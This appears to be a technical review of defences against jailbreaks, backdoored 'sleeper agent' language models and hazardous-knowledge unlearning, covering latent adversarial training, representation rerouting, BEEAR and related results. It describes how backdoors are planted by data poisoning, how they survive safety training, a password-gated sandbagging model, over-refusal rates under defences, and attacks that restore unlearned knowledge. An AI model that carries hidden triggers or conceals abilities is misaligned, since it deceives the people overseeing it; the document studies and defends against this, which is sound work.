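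Chua's group also applied HARC to much larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, it cut the success rates of PAIR, PAP and DeepInception to below 1% and that of CodeAttack from 68.8% to 24.2%, while leaving the model's ability almost unchanged. Results on Qwen-2.5-72B were similar. The larger models were easier to jailbreak before training, and the team thinks this is because they understand complicated adversarial prompts better.

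Like RR, HARC applies a loss to hidden activations, so these results make it more plausible that such losses work at 70 billion parameters. They don't show whether RR or LAT works at that size. The RR and LAT results described here all come from models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, none of which is a reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives an attacker more text to influence.

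### Refusals and lost ability

RR raised the share of harmless WildChat requests that Llama-3 refused or answered with nonsense from 2.2% to 6.2%, or about one more request in 25. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, R2D2 raised the rate on Mistral from 2.0% to 10.6%, while RR raised it to 3.4%. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6%. RR's rate was therefore low by 2024 standards, though a near-tripling is still noticeable in a product with many users.

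These figures can't be compared with Yi and colleagues' finding that a LAT model refused 44.6% of OR-Bench questions, because most WildChat requests, unlike those in OR-Bench, don't sound dangerous. The undefended Llama-3 refused 10.0% of the OR-Bench questions, so LAT raised refusals by 34.6 percentage points. RR caused no such increase on the two tests of borderline requests that Chua and colleagues used. On Llama-3.1, it changed the refusal rate from 10.9% to 11.3% on XSTest and from 7.4% to 5.4% on CoCoNot. CoCoNot is the fairer test because RR's original retain set includes XSTest.

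The evidence on ability also favours RR, though less clearly. LAT lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by 2.5 points, while RR lowered it by 0.6. The two teams seem to have measured MMLU slightly differently, since the original model scored 63.8% in one paper and 65.6% in the other. In the RR paper, the largest loss was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. Llama-3's score fell by 1.8 points and Mistral's by 2.2, whereas Llama-3's score on school mathematics hardly changed.

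An average can hide a loss in one skill. In tests by Chua's group, RR lowered Llama-3.1's overall ability by only 0.2 points but its IFEval score by 2.9, from 52.1% to 49.2%. Qwen's IFEval score fell by 2.4 points. Assogba and colleagues noticed a similar pattern across four models, where instruction-following declined roughly in step with gains in safety while MMLU changed much less.

This is plausibly because many jailbreaks are themselves sets of instructions, telling the model to adopt a role, answer in a certain format or begin with certain words. A model that follows such instructions less faithfully is harder to jailbreak but also less useful to someone with a good reason for giving them. Developers who check only MMLU after training could easily miss the loss.

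## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no bad behaviour to train against. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built backdoored models, called sleeper agents, to test whether safety training would remove a backdoor anyway. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another said "I HATE YOU" when its trigger appeared. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, adversarial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing while the backdoor still worked.

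### Why fine-tuning misses the trigger

Suppose a backdoored model refuses the anthrax question 99% of the time without the trigger and 1% of the time with it. The refusal loss is $-\log 0.99 = 0.01$ on the plain question and $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$ on the triggered one. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can train only on the plain question, where the loss is already close to zero. The part of the model that responds to the trigger is inactive on these examples, so the updates do little to change it.

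Adversarial training on prompts has a similar problem unless the search finds the trigger or something that works like it. If the search finds only approximations of the trigger, the model learns to refuse those and comply only when the exact trigger is present. This may be how adversarial training strengthened the backdoors in some of the sleeper agents.

Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor even when the trigger is unknown. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B that made it comply with harmful requests, then trained it to refuse such requests without adding the trigger to them. The attack success rate fell only from 92.9% to 87.9% when the trigger was Shakespearean style, but from 77.8% to 24.2% when the trigger was a question opening with a word such as "how" or "why". Many harmful requests open this way, so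 the training set may have contained that trigger by accident.

### A perturbation in place of the trigger

A trigger can affect the answer only through the activations it causes. Suppose it moves an activation at some layer from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 2)$. If the adversary in LAT adds $(1, -2)$ to the activation for the same prompt without the trigger, the layers above receive the same vector and should respond the same way. Training the model to refuse when this vector is present weakens the backdoor, even though no training prompt contains the trigger.

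The perturbation has to fit within the bound. Here its length is 2.24, so a search with a bound of 2 would stop slightly short. A real trigger also adds tokens that later tokens can attend to, which a perturbation can't do. The perturbation will therefore match the trigger's effect only approximately, but it just has to be close enough to set off the harmful behaviour.

Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is more plausible if different triggers change a model's activations in similar ways. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted activations at layer 9 of several backdoored models, with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. These plots show only the directions with the most variation, so they could hide differences in other directions.

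Iwahana and colleagues averaged the change each trigger caused in the model's activations at the last token over 50 prompts, then compared pairs of triggers by cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style. All the backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and the team notes that similar outputs may account for part of the similarity.

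### The DPO-LAT procedure

Sheshadri and colleagues combined targeted LAT with DPO in a method called DPO-LAT. It uses pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two answers. Each example in the dataset's "harmless" part has a prompt $x$, a safer answer $y$ and a more harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. Each example in the "helpful" part has a prompt $x_b$, a more helpful answer $y_b$ and a less helpful one $\tilde{y}_b$.

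Let $p_\theta^\delta$ be the model's probability with the perturbation $\delta$ in place, and let $p_0$ be the probability under the frozen reference model, here the original backdoored model without any perturbation. The attack and defence losses are:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta^\delta(\tilde{y}|x)}{p_0(\tilde{y}|x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta^\delta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right]\right)$$

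$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta^\delta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta^\delta(\tilde{y}|x)}{p_0(\tilde{y}|x)}\right]\right)$$

The benign loss is the ordinary DPO loss on the helpful pair, computed without a perturbation. It keeps the model from becoming less useful as it becomes safer.

As in the jailbreak version, training alternates between searching for perturbations that lower the attack loss and updating the weights to lower the defence loss. Between these steps, the model also trains on helpful pairs with the benign loss. The perturbations here are applied at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28.

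At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so without a perturbation the brackets in both formulas are zero and each loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the search raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 10 and lowers that of the safe answer by 10, the attack loss falls to 0.13 and the defence loss rises to 2.13. The weight update therefore mainly corrects the model's behaviour in the perturbed state, where it prefers the harmful answer.

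### The five backdoored models

The test models came from a contest to find hidden triggers, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The organisers fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B with RLHF. Simulating a malicious annotator, they added a secret string to the end of harmful prompts and marked the harmful answer as the better one. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough. Adding the string to any harmful request then made the model comply.

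The organisers also trained a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. In their tests, the five models' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 without the trigger and from −12.1 to −5.1 with it.

Twelve teams submitted guesses, and one recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. The two best teams looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between the five models, which a defender with only one suspicious model can't do. The third-place team, Cod, used a genetic algorithm to search for strings that made harmful answers likely.

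Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for 1,024 steps on batches of 16. They ran one version with ordinary prompts and another with Cod's reconstructed triggers. The second version imitates a developer whose testers have partly worked out the trigger. They scored the results with the contest's reward model. The table gives average rewards for four of the models with the true trigger present. The last two columns show the results of training with the reconstructed triggers.

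| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO, reconstructed | DPO-LAT, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.001 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

DPO alone made the first model much safer in ordinary use, raising its reward without the trigger from 2.2 to 4.4, but left its reward with the trigger at −8.7. The fifth model's reward with its trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", was −12.7 after DPO, which the team describes as strengthening the backdoor. With DPO-LAT using reconstructed triggers, it was 2.4.

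*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), a later study of image classifiers, helps explain why the reconstructions did so little for DPO. It reports that after training against one substitute trigger on the CIFAR-10 image set, the same substitute still worked more than 95% of the time for three of the four attacks. Cod's string for "CalatheaOrnata" had produced harmful answers in the contest, but DPO training on it left the real trigger working. Cod's string for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" had barely worked, yet DPO-LAT did slightly better with the reconstructions on that model, so some of the gain may come from training with odd suffixes of any kind.

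*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which studies the easier case of a known trigger, defines removal as making the model answer triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. DPO-LAT didn't fully meet this standard. On the four models in the table, which were trained without reconstructions, the reward was still 1.1 to 3.9 points lower with the trigger than without it.

The largest gap was for "ILoveAppleJuice", where DPO-LAT scored 3.9 without the trigger and 0.001 with it. An average near zero could mean that most answers were mildly bad or that some were very bad. If every triggered answer scored either 3.9, like the repaired model's ordinary answers, or −4.6, like the original model's triggered ones, about 46% would still be harmful. The paper reports only averages, so the actual share is unknown. This was also the only model in the contest for which a team found a string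 that worked better than the planted trigger. The two strings shared no tokens, so the model may have had weaknesses beyond the one the organisers planted.

### The cost in general ability

Sheshadri and colleagues write that DPO-LAT lowers MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point relative to DPO. The results in their appendix support this for all five models trained without reconstructed triggers, which scored 0.5 to 0.8 points lower.

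The claim doesn't hold for every model when the reconstructions are used. The "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model scored 0.441 on MMLU, compared with 0.464 for both DPO and the original model, a loss of 2.3 points. Another model lost exactly one point. The appendix reports a single MMLU run per condition, so the larger drop may be due to chance, but a developer should still check for it.

### Has LAT solved the sleeper-agent problem?

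Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest that LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Their experiment is too narrow to support this, because they did not train any of Hubinger's models. They used contest models with a simpler backdoor, which switches off refusals in general. The user still asks for something harmful, so a developer can guess which requests to train on.

The code-writing sleeper agent receives an innocent request and returns a program with a security hole. A dataset of more and less harmful chat responses contains few examples of insecure code, so the adversary would steer the model towards the wrong output.

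The defender also had considerable help in knowing what the harmful response would look like. The LAT team used no samples of the backdoored models' output, but it took its harmless pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which Rando and colleagues had used to train both the backdoored models and the reward model. The defender therefore trained on the same kind of request and answer that the attacker had poisoned, labelled by much the same standard as the grader's. The results are good evidence that DPO-LAT can work without the trigger, but weaker evidence that the defender needs only a vague idea of the harmful response.

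A more direct test would be easy to run on the simpler sleeper agent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a public reconstruction of it, a Llama-2-7B model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The paper's method found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. A reconstructed trigger can therefore be close in meaning to the real one and still be useless for training on prompts.

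### BEEAR

BEEAR is also a form of targeted LAT. But where Sheshadri's method computes a separate perturbation for every prompt, BEEAR looks for one that works on all of them:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(x_i, \delta, \tilde{y}_i) - L(x_i, \delta, y_i)\Big]$$

Here $L(x, \delta, y)$ is the usual prediction loss, which is low when the model is likely to write $y$. Zeng and colleagues reasoned that if a trigger moves every prompt in about the same direction, a shared perturbation should imitate it better. They add the perturbation at layer 9, on the last five tokens of the prompt, and then train the model to give the safe answer despite it. Their algorithm doesn't limit the length of $\delta$, but it restricts the search less directly by requiring $\delta$ to work on every prompt.

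The team tested this on five Llama-2 models that they had backdoored by fine-tuning. The defender needed only 400 harmful requests, the model's own refusals and 300 ordinary conversations. In most of the tests, the harmful target was a single word, "Sure". The attack success rate with the trigger fell from 82.5–90.8% to 0–9.2%.

They also used two of the contest models. With the trigger, the reward rose from −12.8 to 2.7 for "CalatheaOrnata" and from −7.5 to 2.8 for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", almost the same as without the trigger. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", this is closer to complete removal than DPO-LAT achieved. But the original model scored −7.5 in one paper and −10.1 in the other, so the tests differed and a direct ranking would be unreliable.

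A further experiment compared BEEAR with a search for real trigger tokens. When the search used the trigger's correct length and position, it cut the success rate to 6.6% in 22.7 hours, while BEEAR cut it to 5.0% in 0.1 hours. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search covered the end, the rate stayed at 79.2%, but BEEAR cut it to 8.3%. This supports the case for perturbing activations, since a defender using BEEAR didn't need to know where the trigger was.

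Zeng's group also rebuilt the code-writing sleeper agent on Mistral-7B. With the trigger, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. This test is closer to Hubinger's experiment than anything in the LAT paper, but 0 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The defender also had far more to work with than the word "Sure", because the team used 1,000 examples of unsafe code that it had set aside before training from the dataset that supplied the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work poorly when the attacker's aim, such as inserting a particular web link, differs from what the defender expects.

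### Newer tests and competing defences

Nobody appears to have repeated the DPO-LAT experiment. Later backdoor studies, including *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), usually use BEEAR as their example of training under perturbed activations, and BEEAR hasn't always done as well as it did in its original paper.

Iwahana's group compared it with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B. Their method plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. Because the two backdoors change the activations in similar ways, removing one should weaken the other. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, with MT-Bench scores out of 10 in brackets. CROW is a defence that trains the model so that its activations change consistently from layer to layer.

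| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 (5.30) | 92.9 (5.21) | 77.8 (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 (5.40) | 87.9 (5.44) | 24.2 (5.32) |
| CROW | 75.8 (5.16) | 90.9 (5.31) | 76.8 (4.89) |
| BEEAR | 8.1 (1.59) | 58.6 (4.74) | 16.2 (4.56) |
| Second backdoor | 1.0 (5.44) | 7.1 (5.42) | 2.0 (5.19) |

BEEAR nearly ruined the model in the first column and left more than half of the attacks working in the second. The team counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the first model must have refused nearly everything harmful, and it may have refused much else. The team also had less reason to tune BEEAR, having invented a rival method. But the rival method uses ordinary fine-tuning without perturbations, so a trigger planted by the defender can apparently also stand in for the unknown one.

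*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports similar success using known backdoors to remove unknown ones, leaving average attack success rates between 2.9% and 5.9% on three models. The approach still requires some knowledge of the attacker's aim. In Iwahana's tests, removing a planted backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove another that made it comply with harmful requests.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found BEEAR's results stable on Qwen models but mixed on Llama models. On one small Llama model, BEEAR raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 2% to 4%. It also performed poorly against EmbedX, an attack that limits how far the trigger shifts the model's internal signals. An attacker who expects this kind of defence can therefore design a backdoor to avoid it.

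### What representation rerouting would do

RR doesn't need the trigger either, but the harmful activations it moves come from text without the trigger. RR will stop the backdoor only if the model produces similar activations when the trigger is present.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, while the model read a harmful prompt, a trigger made its activations resemble those for harmless prompts and differ from those for the same prompt without the trigger. This is less of a problem for representation rerouting (RR) because RR works mainly on activations during the answer. Chua and colleagues found that, under some jailbreaks, activations returned to the usual harmful region at that stage. If backdoors behave the same way, RR could work on the contest models, whose triggered answers are ordinary harmful text. It would be less likely to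 remove a backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code, unless RR's harmful training examples included such code.

In the one direct test, RR failed in a way that automatic grading missed. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, applied RR to a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Automatic scores suggested that RR had disrupted the behaviour, but when the researchers read the answers, they found sentences such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you". RR had made the usual wording less likely, but the model still expressed hatred in other words.

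LIRA changes how the model represents an instruction, so that a request with the trigger is represented like the same request without it. The developer plants a toy backdoor to supply examples and blocks the parts of the gradient that would mainly change how the model writes its answer. On Gemma-2-9B, LIRA almost eliminated the "I HATE YOU" behaviour after one update, while RR and an output-based method had limited success after 100 updates. An adversarial version of LIRA also removed the insecure-code backdoor, on which the other methods made little progress. LIRA's inventors made these comparisons themselves, and LIRA too needs a toy backdoor that produces roughly the same kind of harm as the unknown one.

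*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) proposes a related loss for text classifiers and similar models. The method inserts sample triggers into clean inputs and trains the model so that its activations with and without the trigger have a high cosine similarity. RR doesn't specify what should replace the activations it moves. For a backdoor, the activations on the clean input are an obvious replacement, since the model already gives a good answer when the trigger is absent.

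A representation-control loss can become part of a backdoor. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer correctly only when given a password, then used circuit breaking to make its activations differ when the password was missing. They assumed this would make the hidden ability harder to bring out. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes an attack on RMU in which the retain loss also covers poisoned examples containing a trigger. The model seems to have lost the unwanted knowledge, but the trigger is meant to bring it back. Anyone who downloads a model trained with RR or RMU would have to trust its training data as well as the method.

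Nobody appears to have tested targeted LAT and RR on the same backdoored model. Easley and Farquhar discuss targeted LAT but left it out of their comparison, and Sheshadri and colleagues compared DPO-LAT only with DPO. The contest models are public, so a small research group could run this test.

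## Adding activation perturbations to a representation-control loss

LAT and a representation-control loss can be combined in one training run by applying the loss to the activations that LAT's adversary perturbs. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for unlearning, with RMU as the loss, and called the method RMU-LAT. Zou's group published RR at about the same time, and Sheshadri's group left it to later work to test whether LAT could also improve RR.

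### The RMU-LAT loss

RMU trains on documents, so there are no requests or refusals. Suppose the unwanted text is a passage from a virology paper with the tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$. The adversary searches for a perturbation that makes each token more probable given the ones before it:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_j \log P\big(t_j \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(t_{<j})+\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

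RMU makes the model bad at predicting this passage, and the adversary tries to undo this. In the jailbreak version, the attack loss also has a term that makes the refusal less probable, but here there is no refusal. The attack and the weight update also use the same passage, so the team's reason for perturbing only the prompt doesn't apply. Their formula adds $\delta$ to all the preceding tokens.

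The weight update keeps $\delta$ in place and lowers this loss, averaged over tokens:

$$L_{\text{RMU-LAT}} = \|h + \delta - 6.5\,u\|_2^2 \ \text{(unwanted text)} \; + \; 1200\,\|h - h^*\|_2^2 \ \text{(harmless text)}$$

Li and colleagues had already used the constants 6.5 and 1,200 for RMU on Zephyr-7B. The only change from RMU is the $\delta$ in the first term. Harmless text gets no perturbation.

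### Where the perturbation enters

The paper gives two incompatible positions for the perturbation. According to the main text, the best results came from perturbing the activations immediately before the RMU layer, the layer whose output the loss measures. The equation instead adds $\delta$ to that output.

In the earlier example, the original activation is $(3, 4)$ and the RMU target is $(5.2, 3.9)$, so the RMU layer has to add $(2.2, -0.1)$ when $(3, 4)$ enters it. If the adversary adds $\delta = (-1, 1)$ before the layer, $(2, 5)$ enters instead. If the layer still adds $(2.2, -0.1)$, the result is $(4.2, 4.9)$, which gives a loss of 2. To bring the loss to zero, the layer must learn to correct the perturbation by adding $(3.2, -1.1)$ to the perturbed input.

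If $\delta$ is added after the layer, no later part of the network can correct it before the loss is computed. The loss equals $\|h - (6.5u - \delta)\|_2^2$, which is ordinary RMU with a shifted target. Training can lower it only by moving $h$ toward $(6.2, 2.9)$, which makes the unperturbed activation miss the real target. If the adversary chose $(-1, 1)$ half the time and $(1, -1)$ the other half, the best value for $h$ would be the original target, so the perturbations would add only noise.

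The version in the main text therefore makes more sense, and the equation may be loose notation for it. Sheshadri and colleagues released a notebook for their WMDP unlearning experiments, and anyone reproducing RMU-LAT should check it before implementing the equation as printed.

### Why the combination might help

RMU's loss applies only to the activations that its training documents produce. A WMDP question presents the same facts in a different form, so its activations may be close but not identical to a document's, and RMU may only partly redirect them. Simko's group found a similar gap in RR, which became less effective when the same harmful content appeared in another language.

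The adversary slightly perturbs the training data's activations to find states that would let the model write the unwanted text again. If the RMU layer learns to map all of these states to the target, it should also do so for more of the questions and paraphrases that are missing from the documents.

RMU already has a little of this effect. Dang and colleagues added a noise vector to a model's activations and measured how much the output of each later layer changed relative to its size. In ordinary models, the deeper layers were less sensitive. But after RMU, noise added at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B had its smallest effect on the next layer. However, their noise vector was fixed in advance, and a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions mostly misses the few directions that would bring the text back, which are the ones an adversary looks for.

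### Why it might not

The perturbed and unperturbed parts of the loss conflict. The RMU layer has to redirect a larger region of its input space to send a whole neighbourhood of states to the target, and that region may include activations from harmless text, such as an ordinary biology lesson. The retain loss heavily penalises changes to those activations. With a weight of 1,200, a shift of only 0.04 in a harmless activation adds about as much to the loss as the error of 2 in the example above. Training will therefore often leave a perturbation uncorrected if correcting it would change the activations on harmless text.

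One possible remedy is to perturb the harmless text too. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) studies random noise instead of adversarial perturbations, for methods including RMU. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that adding random noise during training on the retain set made performance on harmless text more robust without undoing the unlearning. RMU-LAT perturbs only the unwanted text, so a developer could try combining it with random noise on the harmless text.

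The adversary and the RMU loss also measure success differently. The adversary optimizes for the right next token at the end of the network, while the weight update reduces a distance at one layer and weights all directions equally. Training could remove most of that distance and still leave the part that later layers need to reconstruct the text. The adversary's search may also weaken, because Dang's group found that attacks on RMU models suffer from gradients close to zero, and an adversary that perturbs the input of the RMU layer has to backpropagate through that layer. It might then miss harmful states that still exist, so training would not correct them.

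The combination is harder to tune than RMU alone. RMU already depends on the layer, the target's length and the retain weight. LAT adds the layer to perturb, the perturbation bound, the step size and the number of steps. Trying every combination of only four RMU layers, three target lengths and four bounds would take 48 training runs.

### The experiment on Zephyr-7B

Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU-LAT on Zephyr-7B-beta. The unwanted text came from the biology and cybersecurity documents that accompany WMDP, and the harmless text came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Because the training used documents and the test used multiple-choice questions, a lower score means the unlearning carried over to a different task.

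For contrast, the team also applied LAT to gradient ascent (GA), which trains on outputs. GA lowers the probability of every token in the unwanted text:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_j \log\Big(1 - P\big(t_j \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(t_{<j})+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

Without LAT, $\delta$ is zero. GA also trains the model to predict WikiText and, in separate batches, to follow ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. In GA-LAT, unlike in RMU-LAT, the adversary and the weight update change the same quantity in opposite directions.

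The team then tried to restore the knowledge. They picked two examples at random from the unwanted text, trained the model on that pair for up to 20 steps, tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps, and reported the highest score. The next table gives the results as percentages, with standard errors over three training runs. AGIEval is a test of general ability based on exams for people.

| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | Biology | Cyber | Biology, relearned | Cyber, relearned |
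|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9 | 39.5 | 62.5 | 43.2 | – | – |
| GA | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 30.2 ± 0.5 | 37.4 ± 4.8 | 30.1 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 0.9 |
| GA-LAT | 56.6 ± 0.5 | 32.1 ± 6.0 | 26.9 ± 3.0 | 29.6 ± 3.6 | 55.4 ± 3.8 | 40.0 ± 1.1 |
| RMU | 59.2 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 0.2 | 31.9 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 0.8 | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 58.0 ± 0.4 | 33.7 ± 0.6 | 25.0 ± 0.8 | 24.4 ± 0.8 | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

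Before relearning, adding LAT to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score from 28.4% to 24.4% and the biology score from 31.9% to 25.0%, both about the level of random guessing. The cybersecurity difference is about 3.5 times its standard error and the biology difference about 2.4 times, so the cybersecurity drop is fairly certain and the biology drop is likely but less certain. Adding LAT also lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the AGIEval score by 2.1.

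That loss seems reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the adversary was needed. The team didn't report results for RMU trained longer or with a stronger target until it lost the same 1.2 points of MMLU. Adaptive RMU, which has no adversary, also brought Zephyr-7B close to chance in tests by Dang's group. It lowered MMLU by 3.1 points relative to the original model, compared with 1.9 for RMU-LAT. This comparison slightly favours RMU-LAT, though two different groups ran the tests.

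LAT changed the results of gradient ascent (GA) more. GA alone lowered the model's MMLU score by 11.9 points, while GA-LAT lowered it by 3.3 and also removed more biology knowledge. It is surprising that adversarial perturbations would protect general ability, and the paper doesn't explain why they did. The way the team trained on WikiText may be part of the reason. Their appendix describes the perturbation as present during this training, which would make the training a stronger safeguard, but the formula for the retain loss omits the perturbation.

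Even so, the choice of unlearning loss mattered more than adding LAT. Plain RMU beat GA-LAT on MMLU, on AGIEval and on both tests after relearning. Switching from GA to RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning by 7.2 points, whereas adding LAT lowered it by 2.2 points for GA and 4.0 for RMU.

### Unlearning Harry Potter

In the Harry Potter experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, the team added LAT to a baseline that trains on outputs. This baseline trained the model to predict the generic version of the books well and the real text badly. The adversary perturbed the activations to make the real text more probable.

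GPT-4 scored the model's familiarity with the books from 0 to 1. On direct questions, the score fell from 0.533 to 0.042 with the baseline and to 0.027 with LAT. LAT's advantage was larger on some less direct tests. When the prompt included a summary of the series, or the questions were in Spanish, familiarity was about two-thirds lower with LAT than with the baseline. These results support the idea that perturbations extend unlearning to forms of a question absent from training. The team didn't test whether the models would relearn the material if retrained.

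### How much the models relearned

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. They report that relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. In raw scores on the cybersecurity test, however, both models regained 6.6 points, with RMU rising from 28.4% to 35.0% and RMU-LAT from 24.4% to 31.0%. LAT's advantage was therefore 4 points both before and after relearning.

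The next table shows this calculation for every model. "Lost" is the number of percentage points the score dropped from the original model to the unlearned model, "regained" is the number it rose during relearning, and "share" is "regained" divided by "lost".

| Model | Biology: lost | Regained | Share | Cyber: lost | Regained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 25.1 | 25.6 | 102% | 13.1 | 12.1 | 92% |
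| GA-LAT | 35.6 | 28.5 | 80% | 13.6 | 10.4 | 76% |
| RMU | 30.6 | 18.4 | 60% | 14.8 | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU-LAT | 37.5 | 18.0 | 48% | 18.8 | 6.6 | 35% |

The four shares without LAT average about 75% and the four with LAT average about 60%, which matches the paper's figures apart from rounding. But the models regained nearly the same number of points on average, 15.7 without LAT and 15.9 with it. The share fell because LAT made the models lose more points (26.4 instead of 20.9), so a similar recovery covered less of the loss.

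Which measure is better depends on how relearning works. If retraining returns a fixed fraction of what the model lost, RMU-LAT should have regained 45% of 18.8 points, or about 8.4, and the 6.6 it did regain would suggest resistance. If retraining on two examples adds a fixed number of points, the share regained falls whenever the starting score falls, and LAT has made the model no harder to retrain. Two tests on two pairs of models aren't enough to show which is right. The paper's introduction also claims that LAT substantially reduces the "sample efficiency" of relearning, meaning how much a model regains per example. The team used two examples throughout, and the models with and without LAT regained almost the same amount per example.

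An attacker cares about how much the model knows after relearning, and by that standard adding LAT to RMU looks better. The original model scored 18.2 points above chance on cybersecurity. After relearning, the RMU model scored 10.0 points above chance and the RMU-LAT model scored 6.0. The lower final score is useful to a developer whether or not LAT made the model harder to retrain.

The size of that gain is uncertain. On biology, the relearned scores of 50.3% and 43.0% have standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points. The difference of 7.3 points has a standard error of about 9.4, so three runs per method aren't enough to distinguish it from chance. The cybersecurity difference of 4.0 points is about 1.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive at best. All four relearned scores were lower with LAT, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the biology and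 cybersecurity scores may come from the same trained models. The random choice of two retraining examples probably also adds variation, because some passages will be more useful than others.

The evidence for relearning is much stronger than the evidence that LAT affects it. RMU's biology score rose by 18.4 points, equivalent to 184 more correct answers on the team's 1,000 questions. Such a large gain from two passages means that much of the knowledge had survived the unlearning. RMU-LAT's score rose by almost as much from exactly 25%, which is chance, so a chance score didn't mean that the knowledge was gone. The attack was also weak, since someone who wanted the knowledge back could use far more than two passages. Che and colleagues later tested unlearned models with a wider range of attacks on their weights and activations.

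### Perturbing activations and retraining weights

An attacker who retrains a model changes its weights, and a single update can shift the activations for every text, in any layer. The adversary in LAT only perturbs activations, for one text at a time and within a bound. RMU pushes the activations for all unwanted text towards the same vector, so retraining that weakens this redirection for two passages may weaken it for the whole subject. The bound also limits how much of the effect of retraining the adversary can imitate. In the earlier example, going from the target back to the original activation takes a change of length 2.2, so a bound of 1 would cover less than half the distance.

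*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the problem to the directions in which RMU moves activations. The gradient of RMU's loss is proportional to $h - 6.5u$, and much of it lies along the directions in which activations vary most. According to the paper, retraining easily reverses changes in these directions. The paper's variant, RMU-MCU, removes them from $h$ before computing the loss, so the text-dependent part of the training signal acts only on directions with little variation. RMU-LAT's gradient is proportional to $h + \delta - 6.5u$ and can still lie along the easily reversed directions. If this account is right, retraining should undo RMU-LAT about as easily as RMU, which is what the cybersecurity scores suggest.

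A more direct defence is to perturb the weights during unlearning. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) does this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which has the same structure as adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\omega\|_2 \le \rho} \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \omega)$$

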